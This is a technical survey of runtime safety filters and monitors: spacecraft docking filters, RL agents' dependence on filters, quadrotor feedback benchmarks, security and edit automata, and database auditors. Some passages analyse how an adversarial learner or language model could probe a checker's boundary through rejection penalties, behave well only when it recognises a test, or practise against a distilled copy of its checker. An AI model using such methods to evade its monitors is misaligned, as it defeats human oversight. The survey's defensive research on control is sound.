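- Plan C switches to the fallback and stays there until a stated condition holds. It applies when Plan B is not enough, when a fault undermines Plan B's guarantee, or when a human operator wants to pause and investigate.
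- Plan D also stays in force, but its only aim is to prevent the loss of the spacecraft. In "sun safe mode", for example, the spacecraft points its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth, and abandons everything else.

Plan B is unlatched, while Plans C and D are latched. An unlatched filter can evaluate each command independently of earlier ones, but a latched filter has to store the fact that it has taken over until a release condition is met. That condition might be that the spacecraft has reached a particular path, or that a human has supervised a restart of the computer.

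Latching gives up more of the mission, so it makes sense when the controller itself is in doubt and not just its latest command. Claude Code's auto mode similarly combines the two approaches, latching only after repeated rejections.

### Agents that trained with a filter

If a filter fixes every dangerous command, a controller that learns by trial and error may never learn to avoid them. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 neural networks, or agents, to see whether this happens. They compared 88 settings, training ten agents in each with different random seeds, which fix the random numbers used in training. They then tested every agent with the filter on and off. An agent *depends* on the filter if it cannot behave safely and succeed without it.

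In the docking task, the deputy starts at rest 100 to 150 m away and must come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. Some agents lost points during training each time the filter intervened. The table shows how often agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, docked in the two-dimensional version.

| Filter | No penalty, filter on | No penalty, filter off | Penalty, filter on | Penalty, filter off |
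|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Implicit switching | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Explicit optimising | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| Implicit optimising | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

For agents with implicit switching and no penalty, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% when the filter was off. The penalty reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. In three dimensions, penalised agents with the same filter did not depend on it. They docked 89% of the time with the filter on and 92% with it off, and triggered it about once in a thousand runs.

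The penalty may have been too small. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points, while docking earned 1 point. In two dimensions, the penalised agents triggered the implicit switching filter 108 times per run on average, losing only about 0.11 points. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

Agents can also depend on the filter in ways that success rates don't measure. In the table, agents trained with explicit switching docked about as often with the filter off as with it on, even without a penalty. But with the filter off, they broke the speed limit on an average of 155 out of 230 steps, because they had not learned to obey it.

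Training with a filter also does not fully explain why some agents do worse without one. Agents that trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for breaking the speed limit docked 73% of the time with the implicit switching filter on and 27% without it, although Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can form only in agents that trained with a filter. These agents' rewards had not taught them to respect the limit. A third group, which trained without a filter but lost points for breaking the limit, docked 91% of the time with the filter and 93% without it.

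Penalties without a filter were the most effective setting overall. However, the agents have to break the limit to learn from the penalty, which is fine in a simulator but not with a real spacecraft. Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with a penalty when training itself has to be safe.

### Why some agents came to depend on the filter

Hamilton and colleagues attribute the differences between agents with identical settings to the random seed. The likely mechanism is that, with a filter on, an agent can succeed either by braking in time or by rushing towards the chief and letting the filter brake. Without a penalty, both approaches earn nearly the same reward, so the agent may settle on whichever it happens to discover first. PPO learns from the agent's own current behaviour, which would tend to reinforce an early habit. This fits the finding that dependence on the filter was more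 common with PPO than with SAC, the other algorithm in the study.

The evidence on seeds is weaker than it looks, though, because the published success rates pool all the runs in a setting. A rate of 34% could mean that three or four of the ten agents nearly always docked, or that all ten docked about a third of the time. Hamilton and colleagues infer differences between agents from the wide spread of results, but a 34% success rate produces a wide spread in either case. The SAC agents hardly ever docked, so their results cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

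Optimising filters produced the largest gaps when there was no penalty, and they intervened far more often than switching filters. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding broke the speed limit about once per run when the filter was off. The explicit switching filter also intervened about once per run, but the explicit optimising filter changed 135 of these agents' 794 commands (17%) because it acts before the spacecraft reaches the limit.

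Those corrections were usually small. Among penalised agents, the explicit optimising filter changed a command by 0.27 units on average, compared with 2.06 for the implicit switching filter. The intervention rate alone would therefore make correction look much more disruptive than it is, so a comparison between replacement and correction has to measure the size of the changes as well as their number.

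Hamilton and colleagues found explicit switching the best filter to train with. It intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent experiences a wider range of situations. Agents trained with the optimising filters had their first successes sooner, but those trained with switching tended to perform better in the end.

### From docking to fourteen rules at once

Both studies are several years old, and researchers in the programme have since moved on to harder problems. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe a system for inspecting satellites that enforces 14 safety constraints at once, including keeping clear of other spacecraft, not pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun, and keeping the battery charged.

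The system enforces most of its safety rules by correcting the agent's commands. The optimising filter looks for one command that satisfies many rules together, whereas a switching design may need a separate reaction for each danger. Some rules, such as a cap on total fuel use, do not fit the mathematics of barrier constraints, so the system enforces them by switching to the backup controller. The team tested its controllers and filters on flying drones that imitated the motion of satellites, and the agent stayed on task and within its limits despite disturbances.

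The 2025 account also restates the finding on dependence as a claim that agents will come to depend on the filter unless the rewards reinforce safe behaviour, for example by penalising interventions. The results from the 880 agents support a weaker claim. Agents in some settings without a penalty did not become dependent, as with the pendulum that Hamilton and colleagues also tested, while agents in some settings with a penalty did.

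Correction is also fast enough for real spacecraft computers if engineers choose the right type of filter. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed optimising filters on a radiation-tolerant processor and three commercial boards. On the radiation-tolerant processor, the explicit filter took at most 0.42 milliseconds and the implicit filter at most about 10. A third type, meant for systems that issue commands less often, needs a slower solver and sometimes failed to finish within 60 seconds, so it needs a fallback for when no correction arrives.

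The commercial boards were slower, perhaps partly because they ran Python while the radiation-tolerant processor ran C++. The explicit filter's longest calculation took between 14 and 148 milliseconds, depending on the board. At ten commands a second, a 148-millisecond calculation would miss its deadline, although the typical time was under 7 milliseconds. These measurements do not match the 2025 account, which reports maximum times well below 2 milliseconds on both kinds of processor for most filters.

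### Keeping the filter on for good

Dependence on the filter is a problem mainly if someone removes it or it stops working. More recent research often assumes that the filter will stay in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not limit how well an agent eventually performs. The agent can ignore safety and concentrate on its task, provided the filter keeps it within the safe set.

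Two papers treat adaptation to the filter as an advantage. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and compete with the same filter in place, and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The filter first searches for the safe action closest to the one proposed, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. In *FAITH* (2026), which also uses a learned filter, agents that had not trained with the filter's corrections earned lower scores because they did not adapt to them. These agents may also have become slightly less safe.

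These results do not carry over easily to language models. In docking, an agent that relies on the filter to brake is safe as long as the filter works, because the filter's rules cover every command. A language-model checker misses some harmful outputs, and a model that had learned to rely on the checker for safety would have no restraint of its own in those cases. Training could also reward the model for harmful outputs that got through. Testing a model with its checker switched off, in a setting where it can do no damage, would help show how much of its good behaviour comes from the checker. This test would work better for a faulty model than for an adversarial one, which might behave well if it recognised the test.

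## Quadrotor experiments on what a learning policy is told

The docking agents behaved differently depending on whether they lost points each time the filter intervened. Krasowski and colleagues studied this kind of feedback more systematically in a benchmark first posted in 2022. It compares replacement, correction and restriction, and varies what the learning algorithm receives after a rejection.

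The main task is to keep a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) hovering at a fixed point despite random gusts. The drone moves in a vertical plane, and the policy sets its thrust and tilt. The policy earns more reward the closer the drone stays to the target. A second task, balancing a pendulum, was so easy that most of the methods performed similarly.

All the experiments use the same checker, which accepts an action only if the drone would still be inside a precomputed region of recoverable states one step later, whatever the gust. Krasowski and colleagues trained policies with five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO), using ten random seeds for each.

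### Where the rejected actions go

A policy that learns by trial and error gets data on the effects of only those actions the machine carries out, so the response to a rejection also affects what data the policy learns from. Suppose a policy chooses among five thrust levels with probabilities of 20%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 30%, and the checker rejects levels 4 and 5. The table shows how often the drone then uses each of the other levels.

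| Response | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct to the nearest safe level | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Replace with a random safe level | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Replace with a fixed fallback (here level 2) | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Use the policy's next-ranked safe level | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Restrict the policy to safe levels | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Correction moves rejected proposals to the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves few safe actions for the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the drone with almost none. A fixed fallback replaces every rejected proposal with the same command. Random replacement spreads the substitutes evenly across the safe set, which gives the policy more varied experience but makes less use of what it has already learned.

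The next-ranked option comes from a 2018 design by Mohammed Alshiekh and co-authors. Their policy ranks several actions, and the checker carries out the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none of them is safe. This is close to resampling, because the replacement still comes from the untrusted policy. If the checker can make mistakes, a ranked list would give a hostile policy several chances at once to get an unsafe action approved, whereas a random or fixed replacement gives it no control over what happens after a rejection.

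Restriction preserves the policy's relative preferences, so level 1 stays twice as likely as level 2. Restriction is harder when actions vary continuously. The benchmark's version squeezes the full range of commands into the permitted range. If commands run from 0 to 10 and the checker permits 3 to 7, a request for 8 becomes 6.2, and a request for 6 becomes 5.4 even though 6 was permitted. The permitted range must also have the same centre as the full range, which can rule out many safe actions.

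### Four training records

After each step, the learning algorithm stores a record of the situation, an action, the reward and the new situation. If the checker changed the action, the designer must decide which action to store and whether to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose the policy outputs level 5, the checker substitutes level 3, the reward is 0.8 points, and the penalty is 0.5.

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
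|---|---|---|
| Original action | 5 | 0.8 |
| Original action with a penalty | 5 | 0.3 |
| Executed action | 3 | 0.8 |
| Both | 5, and separately 3 | 0.3, and separately 0.8 |

The original-action record is misleading because it pairs level 5 with the results of level 3. The penalty marks level 5 as a bad choice but does not identify a better one. The executed-action record is accurate about level 3 but omits level 5, so nothing in it discourages the policy from choosing level 5 again. Storing both gives the policy the most information.

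### Which combinations worked best

Every method kept the drone within its limits, as expected from the proof. Without a checker, policies from three of the five algorithms had violation rates of 94% to 96% in the final tests.

The figures below are the published test results averaged over the five algorithms. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. Intervention rates are in brackets.

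| Record | Correct | Replace with a random safe action | Replace with the fallback's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original action | −0.24 (37%) | −0.18 (8%) | −0.23 (20%) |
| Original action with a penalty | −0.21 (24%) | −0.16 (6%) | −0.19 (4%) |
| Executed action | −0.27 (44%) | −0.25 (36%) | not tested |
| Both | −0.24 (30%) | −0.24 (17%) | not tested |

Replacement beat correction with every record tested for both, and the penalty record was the best for every response. Random replacement with a penalty earned the most reward, while the fallback with a penalty needed the fewest interventions. The differences in reward are modest, though. With random replacement, the penalty improved the average by only 0.02 and made TD3 slightly worse.

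The poor results for the executed-action record come almost entirely from PPO, which is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy. After PPO was trained with that record, the checker still overrode it on 68% to 86% of steps. The record made little difference to the other three algorithms, which can learn from actions they did not choose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only for algorithms that can learn from such actions.

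Restriction achieved the best reward of any method with TD3 (−0.16) but one of the worst with the continuous version of PPO (−0.43). Its intervention rate is not comparable with the other methods' rates because it measures the size of the permitted set.

Krasowski and colleagues advise against correction unless the engineers already have the formulas for it, partly because small numerical errors can leave the optimisation without a solution. The docking researchers preferred correction for real operations but switching for training, so the two groups disagree less than it seems. Replacement may be better for learning, and correction for running a finished controller.

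Random replacement also works unusually well for a hovering drone, because any verified action is harmless and lasts only a moment. Replacing a proposed change to an online shop's software with a random acceptable one would be useless.

### Why a penalty helps

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the benchmark, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a problem they call *action aliasing*. Correction turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so they earn the same reward.

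Suppose the highest safe command is 6. Proposals of 7 and 10 both become 6, and both earn whatever 6 earns. Beyond the limit, the reward is flat:

reward for proposing a = r(6) for every a > 6.

A learning algorithm that follows the slope of the reward gets no signal to move from 10 back towards 6. A constant penalty lowers the reward for rejected proposals, but by the same amount for 7 as for 10. A penalty proportional to the correction, k(a − 6), gives the reward a slope of −k, so the reward rises as the proposal moves back towards the limit. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none, and a later study that confirmed this on real quadrotors.

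They also compare two ways of including the checker in training. In the first, the algorithm treats the checker as part of the outside world and learns its effects from experience. In the second, the algorithm treats the checker as the last stage of the policy and calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the corrected action. Aliasing did more damage in the second, because the calculated slope is exactly zero in some directions. With a suitable penalty, however, the second could match or beat the first.

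### How the same signal can locate the boundary

The penalty helps an honest learner avoid actions that the checker would reject, but an adversarial learner could presumably use it to find exactly where the checker starts rejecting actions. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved a policy that was trying to defeat its checker.

How much a learner can find out about the limits depends on the penalty. With a constant penalty, each proposal reveals only whether it was acceptable. If there is a single limit somewhere between 0 and 10, a learner could halve the remaining range with each proposal and locate the limit to within about 0.01 after ten proposals. With a proportional penalty, one proposal over the limit is enough. If k is 0.1 and a proposal of 10 loses 0.4 points, the proposal was 4 over the limit, so the limit is 6. The proportional penalty helps an honest learner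 most, but it also discloses the most.

Leaving out the penalty would not stop the policy from learning where the boundary is. In one of the experiments in *FAITH*, which uses a learned filter, a simulated object must stay between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at −2 and 2. The policy learned from the task reward alone, with no penalty for interventions. It still learned to travel to the edge of the recoverable states and brake there, and it scored −220.6, close to the −219.4 of a mathematically optimal controller.

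This is harmless only with a proven checker, because a policy can exploit a fallible one without any hostile intent. When the researchers trained the *FAITH* filter with half the usual maximum weight on safety, the object stayed within its limits in 99.99% of runs. With a quarter of the usual maximum, it stayed within them in only 0.01% of runs, and the policy, which was only seeking reward, raised its score to −208.2.

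A language model's outputs do not lie on a single scale, so it could not find a limit by binary search. But penalising every rejected output would still favour harmful outputs that the checker misses. The developer would therefore need a second checker, whose verdicts are never used in training, to measure how much harm the first one lets through.

### What a policy can observe after training

Training records change the policy, and in these experiments learning stops before deployment. A trained policy can still react to what it observes while running.

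*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of feedback. Its policy chooses a command and how long to wait before issuing the next one, since fewer updates save computing time and bandwidth. During training, the policy loses 100 points each time a backup controller takes over. Both during and after training, it also observes a flag that shows whether the backup was active on the previous step.

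Disabling the override and its penalty made the policies less useful as well as less safe. The average wait between commands fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The override apparently let the policies learn to wait longer, because the backup caught their mistakes. Using the penalty without the override led to waits 21% to 52% shorter than the full system's and violation rates of up to 35%. Haroon and colleagues did not test the flag separately, so its contribution is unknown.

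Hiding the flag would not necessarily keep the policy from detecting an override. If the policy commands full thrust and the drone sinks, the next observation reflects the descent, and a policy with some memory could compare that observation with its command.

The same distinction probably applies to language models. A model with fixed weights learns nothing permanent from a rejection, but the rejection stays in its context and can influence its next attempt. Preventing leakage would therefore require both hiding rejections from the model during the session and removing them from any logs later used to train a new model.

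### Training through a filter that stays on

In *FAITH*, policies benefited from adapting to their filter on Car-Circle, a simulated driving task. Policies trained with the filter in place scored 19.20 on average and were safe in every test, while those given the filter only after training averaged 8.96 and were safe 98.44% of the time. The difference in safety could be chance, because it rests on three training runs of each kind.

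The method also worked on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. When the robot walked near an area representing a person, it stayed out in 99.95% of trials, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. When the researchers pushed the robot, it stayed out in 85% of trials, compared with 22% without the filter, but its reward fell by about a third because it would fall away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance.

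*Turning Safety into Competence* tested this approach in a race between two four-legged robots. Each tries to reach the other's line, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained through a filter, with no added penalty for triggering it, won more often than policies from eight other safe-training methods. This is evidence about how the approach performs against hostile opponents, but the experiment didn't test a policy that was trying to defeat its own filter's designers.

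### Removing the filter after training

Some designers want the filter only during training. A filter that coordinates a team of robots needs every robot's position and proposed action, and the computation grows quickly with the size of the team. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, report that one correction for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the time available, while a policy running separately on each robot took 0.6 milliseconds.

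Policies that had trained with SAC and a filter collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was switched off, a far worse result than most of the docking agents had. Gadipudi and colleagues say this happened because aliasing had made unsafe proposals look as good as safe ones, and because the filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the policies had no experience of getting out of them.

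Their remedy trains the policy only on executed actions, with an algorithm that never estimates the value of actions missing from the records. The researchers also generate artificial situations in which robots are about to collide, compute the filter's response to each, and train the policy to copy that response. No robot has to enter these situations during training.

They prove that small copying errors do not build up, at least for robots that can set their velocity directly. The filter applies the same kind of barrier constraint as in docking, so a robot's margin h may shrink no faster than αh. If the policy never breaks this rule by more than ν, the robot can go at most ν/α past its margin. For example, if α is 2 per second and ν is 0.1 m/s, that limit is 5 cm. At that point the rule requires the robot to back away at 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m/s, which cancels the largest possible error.

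In tests with teams of up to three robots, each able to sense only its surroundings, there were no collisions in 1,800 episodes. If those episodes were a random sample, the true collision rate would be below about 0.17% with 95% confidence. *CBF-RL* (2025), an earlier method for single robots that combines a filter with a safety term in the reward, led to collisions in up to 44% of episodes in the same scenes. However, when each robot could observe the whole scene, the new policies led to collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. A policy trained with three robots could run on a team of twenty, but it stayed free of collisions only in teams of up to eight.

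Training the policy to copy the filter gives it far more information than a penalty does, because it learns the filter's outputs in the most dangerous situations. That is reasonable for a robot that only needs to learn good habits. With an adversarial model and a fallible checker, it would probably give the model a copy of the checker to practise on. The proof also requires the policy to keep following the rule after the filter is removed, and a model with its own aims might stop following it then.

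## Program monitors that halt, suppress or insert actions

A checker for a drone can judge each command on its own, by testing whether the drone could still recover afterwards. But many rules for software cover several actions together, such as "close every file you open" or "pay for whatever you take". Computer security researchers have worked out which of these rules a checker can enforce, depending on whether it can only stop the program or can also drop actions and add its own.

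In this literature the checker is a *monitor*, which receives the untrusted program's actions one at a time. Like the proofs for Simplex, the theorems hold even if the program is hostile, as long as it cannot tamper with or bypass the monitor.

### Monitors that can only halt the program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that end a program when its next action would break a rule, as firewalls and most operating-system protections do. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite step and cannot be undone. Formally, if a run σ breaks the rule, σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that every continuation of σ′ also breaks it.

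"Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property. Schneider describes its monitor as a *security automaton*, a set of states with a list of the actions permitted in each. The automaton for this property has two states. It starts in "no file read", which permits every action. Reading a file moves it to "file read", which permits every action except sending messages. If the program attempts an action that the current state does not permit, the monitor halts the program.

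"Close every file you open" is not a safety property. However long a file has been open, the program could still close it, so no single step makes the violation final.

Schneider also considered notifying the program of the rejected action so that it can try another, which amounts to resampling. This option may let the program get more work done, but it doesn't let monitors enforce any more rules. If monitors always had to resample instead of halting the program, they could enforce fewer. Suppose a program must serve each waiting customer within ten steps, and two customers have both waited nine. The program can serve only one of them in the next step, so any step it takes will break the rule, and the monitor has to halt it.

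### Soundness and transparency

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) introduced monitors that can do more than halt a program. A *suppression automaton* can also drop single actions and let the program continue. An *insertion automaton* can halt the program or add actions that it did not attempt. An *edit automaton* can do all three.

Ligatti and his co-authors set two requirements for comparing these monitors. Let σ be the sequence of actions the program attempts and M(σ) the sequence the monitor outputs.

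- *Soundness*: M(σ) obeys the rule for every σ.
- *Transparency*: if σ already obeys the rule, then M(σ) is equivalent to σ.

Engineers decide what counts as equivalent. In some systems, for example, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once.

Soundness by itself is easy to achieve, because a monitor that outputs nothing is sound for every rule in the theory. The transparency requirement rules out such a monitor, much as the transparency theorem for Black-Box Simplex rules out a decision module that rejects every plan.

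Under this theory, a program that has done nothing has broken no rule. That assumption is reasonable for a shop's software, but not for a car heading for a wall, which will crash if its software does nothing.

### A program that must pay for its apples

Ligatti and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small market. The action take(n) takes n apples, and pay(n) pays for them. A purchase needs both actions, in either order.

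Suppose the program attempts take(3). Its actions so far don't show whether it will go on to pay. If a halting monitor allows the action and the program then quits without paying for the apples, the monitor is not sound. If the monitor halts the program, it may have stopped a customer who was about to pay, so it is not transparent.

Suppression alone does not solve the problem, because the monitor can drop take(3) but cannot restore it when the payment comes. Insertion alone does not solve it either, because the monitor could add a payment but could not then remove the program's own payment.

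An edit automaton can hold the first action back and release both together:

| Program attempts | Monitor lets out | Monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| take(3) | nothing | take(3) |
| pay(3) | take(3), pay(3) | nothing |
| take(5) | nothing | take(5) |
| browse | a warning | nothing, since the purchase is cancelled |

A halting monitor would be enough if the market changed the rule to "take only what you have already paid for". The new rule is a safety property, because a customer breaks it at a definite step, by taking an unpaid apple. But it would reject customers who take first and pay afterwards, and it protects only the seller. Schneider gives a similar example in which a seller who has received payment may do nothing except deliver the service. A halting monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else, but it can't make the seller deliver.

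Ligatti and colleagues prove that, for programs that eventually stop, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a finished run. The automaton holds back every action until the whole sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them. If the program stops while actions are still held, the automaton will have released only the longest opening part of the sequence that obeyed the rule.

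Holding actions back until they are known to be acceptable does not always work for programs that may run indefinitely, such as web servers. Suppose a customer always takes the next apples before paying for the last ones, so that every purchase is eventually paid for but one is always unpaid. A monitor that had to preserve the original order would hold everything back forever. If the order of separate purchases doesn't matter, the monitor can release each purchase when its payment arrives.

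Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), identify a large class of rules, called *infinite renewal properties*, that a monitor can enforce by holding actions back until the run so far obeys the rule. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do, so the monitor keeps getting chances to release the actions it holds. The class includes every safety property and some non-safety properties.

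### When the program cannot wait

This depends on the monitor being able to delay an action while the program continues. Ligatti and colleagues also examined monitors that must pass on each acceptable action before receiving the next. Under this restriction, if the program can attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties, so editing doesn't let a monitor enforce any more of them.

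The proof supposes that a sequence of actions breaks the rule but some continuation of it would obey. If the program stops there, a sound monitor must have changed something. If the program continues in the way that obeys the rule, the monitor must have changed nothing. The monitor has to act before the next action arrives, so it cannot satisfy both conditions. It can therefore enforce only rules under which a sequence that breaks the rule has no continuation that obeys it, which is the definition of a safety property.

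Editing can still help if engineers know something about the program in advance. Ligatti and colleagues describe programs that always acquire a resource, use it up to twice and then release it. If the operator wants to allow only one use, a monitor that halts the program at the second use leaves the resource locked, because the program never reaches the release. A suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the release through, while an insertion automaton adds the release itself before halting. Blocking can fail in the same way halfway through a move between databases, because the remaining steps never run.

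Programs often need the result of one action before they can choose the next. Suppose take(3) returns the price of the apples. The monitor won't release the apples until the program pays, but the program can't pay until it gets the price, so neither can proceed. The theory of edit automata doesn't capture this problem because its actions have no results. *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) sets out to correct this.

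### Monitors that must return a result

The *mandatory results automaton* model assumes that the program waits for a result after every action. When the program attempts an action, the monitor can send an action to the underlying system or return a result to the program. When the system returns a result, the monitor can pass it on, change it, or send the system another action first.

Ligatti and Reddy give two examples. In one, a program requests a list of files. The monitor lets the request through, receives a list containing "foo.txt" and ".hidden", and returns only "foo.txt". In the other, a program tries to shut the computer down, and the monitor prompts the user to confirm. If the user agrees, the monitor shuts the computer down. Otherwise, it returns an empty result and the program continues.

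Edit automata could not represent either monitor, because both depend on results. But the new monitors cannot hold an action back indefinitely to see what the program does next. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, found that they can enforce every safety property and some other rules. On balance, Ligatti and Reddy rank them above halting monitors and below edit automata.

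Because this monitor cannot wait, sound enforcement requires that each time an action or result arrives, either the run would be acceptable if it stopped there, or the monitor has a single output that would make it acceptable. An edit automaton can wait for the program to complete a purchase, but this monitor must be able to correct the run itself at every step.

The monitor could still delay the apples by answering take(3) with an invented price, waiting for the payment, and only then carrying out both actions. This works if the invented price is correct and the apples are still available. If the market has sold out by then, the monitor can cancel the payment, but the program may already have promised the apples to someone else.

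Coding assistants mostly resemble the programs in this model, since they read the output of one command before choosing the next. This suggests, as an inference from the theory, that a checker can seldom hold back a single command and wait. Changes to code are an important exception. The assistant can edit and test a separate copy of the shop's software, where every command returns a real result, and the checker can hold back the whole change until it is complete. That doesn't work for an email to a supplier, because a copy of the software cannot produce the supplier's reply.

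### Where the theorems do not apply

Some actions are outside the monitor's control. "No customer waits more than 30 seconds" is a safety property, but Schneider points out that no monitor of this kind can enforce it, because halting the program does not stop the clock. Halting can enforce a limit of 30 program steps, although the customer may then wait forever. Basin and co-authors (2012) refined Schneider's theory to account for this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) extends this to a range of levels of control.

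Editing monitors are also harder to combine than halting monitors. Several halting monitors on the same program enforce all their rules together, because stopping a program earlier never breaks a safety property. But an action that one editing monitor inserts may break another's rule, and Ligatti and Reddy leave open which rules a combination of such monitors enforces. A company that adds a second checker to its coding assistant can therefore be more confident of the result if both checkers only block. If either one substitutes outputs, the other should probably check the substitutes too.

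The theorems also require a rule precise enough for a computer to decide whether a run obeys it. Even "send no messages after reading a file" takes work to make precise. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deeply hidden, and the rule has to list them all. "Make no change that harms the shop's customers" has no precise definition. A language-model checker can only estimate harm, and the soundness proofs do not cover a monitor that makes mistakes.

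Rules about *information flow*, which limit what an observer can infer about a secret, can be precise and still be impossible for these monitors to enforce exactly. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and publishes a 0 when the secret is 0. Whether this reveals the secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been 1. If it would still have published 0, an observer learns nothing, but if it would have published 1, the observer learns the secret. The monitor can't distinguish these cases because it receives only the actions of the run that happens, which are the same in both.

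A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as banning all messages once the program has read the secret, but such a rule also blocks harmless messages.

Blocking only some messages can create a leak. Schneider observes that a set of possible runs may reveal nothing while a subset of it does. If a program publishes random guesses at a customer's year of birth, the guesses reveal nothing because they are unrelated to the true year. If a checker then blocks false statements, it stops every wrong guess, so an observer who knows how the checker works can learn the year from the first guess that gets through.

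## Databases that refuse or lie to protect a secret

The checker that blocked wrong guesses at a customer's year of birth revealed the year by blocking them. Database researchers have studied this kind of leak for decades, because many people need to query records that contain secrets. In their setting, the untrusted party is the user, the stored data are accurate, and a checker decides whether to release each answer.

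Suppose a database holds three employees' bonuses, a, b and c, in thousands of pounds. Users may ask for the largest bonus in a group but must not learn what any one person received. A user asks for the largest of a, b and c, and the answer is 9. She then asks for the largest of a and b.

- If the answer is 9, it is safe to give. Either a or b could be the 9, and c could be anything up to 9.
- If the answer is lower, say 7, it would reveal that c is 9, so the database refuses.

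A user who knows this rule knows that the database refuses only in the second case. The refusal hides the 7, but she can infer from it that c is 9, which is the fact the refusal was meant to protect.

### Refusing without consulting the data

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) removes this leak with a checker, called an auditor, that decides whether to refuse using only the past questions and answers, not the bonuses themselves. It refuses a question if any set of bonuses that fits the past answers would make the new answer harmful.

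In the example, the auditor has only the fact that the largest of the three bonuses is 9. If a, b and c were 5, 7 and 9, giving the largest of a and b would reveal c. The auditor therefore refuses, even if a is really 9 and answering would have been harmless. The user has the same information as the auditor and could have predicted the refusal by simulating its decision, so she learns nothing new from the refusal.

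The drawback of simulatable auditing is more refusals. If each employee is equally likely to have the largest bonus, the original rule refuses one time in three, while the simulatable auditor refuses every time. Two-thirds of the simulatable auditor's refusals withhold a harmless answer.

For some questions, the new rule adds no refusals. If the user learns the sum of a, b and c and then asks for the sum of a and b, the difference is c, whatever the values are. Even the original rule would always refuse the second question, so the refusal reveals nothing about the values.

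*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditing method that considers everything revealed by past refusals, as well as past answers, when it judges the next question. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, also describes offline auditing, which looks for breaches after the answers have gone out. An offline auditor never refuses a question, so no information leaks through refusals, but it can't prevent the breaches it finds.

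### Refusing, lying or doing both

Secrets can also be facts, such as a diagnosis. *Controlled query evaluation* protects these facts from a user who could infer them by combining several answers. A checker, called a censor, keeps a log of what the user already knows, including every answer so far. Before each new answer, it tests whether the answer and the log together would imply any fact on a list of secrets.

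A censor is safe if, for every secret and every series of questions, another possible database would have given exactly the same answers and the secret is false in that database. This has to hold even if the user knows the list of secrets and the censor's algorithm. Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025) justify this assumption in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* by noting that the attacker could be an insider who designed the system.

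Biskup and Bonatti (2002), in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, compare censors that refuse, censors that lie, and censors that do both. Suppose an employer queries a database about a job applicant who has cancer but not AIDS, and both diagnoses are on the list of secrets. The employer asks three questions in this order:

| Question | True answer | Refusing only | Lying only | Both |
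|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer or AIDS? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Cancer? | yes | refused | no | refused |
| AIDS? | no | refused | no | refused |

A censor that only refuses must refuse whenever either possible answer, the true one or the false one, would reveal a secret. If it refused to discuss cancer only when the applicant had it, the refusal would reveal the diagnosis. It therefore also refuses when the applicant is healthy, although the policy would allow it to disclose good health. Honest users lose these harmless answers, but they can rely on every answer they do get. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert give the example of a hospital, where doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication.

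A censor that only lies gives the opposite of the true answer whenever the truth would reveal too much. Suppose it truthfully confirmed that the applicant has cancer or AIDS, which reveals neither diagnosis. If the employer then asked about cancer, "yes" would reveal one secret and "no" would imply the other. Researchers call this a hopeless situation. To avoid it, the censor has to hide the fact that at least one secret is true, so it lies in answer to the first question. With a long list of secrets, even a vague question can trigger a lie, and honest users may act on it.

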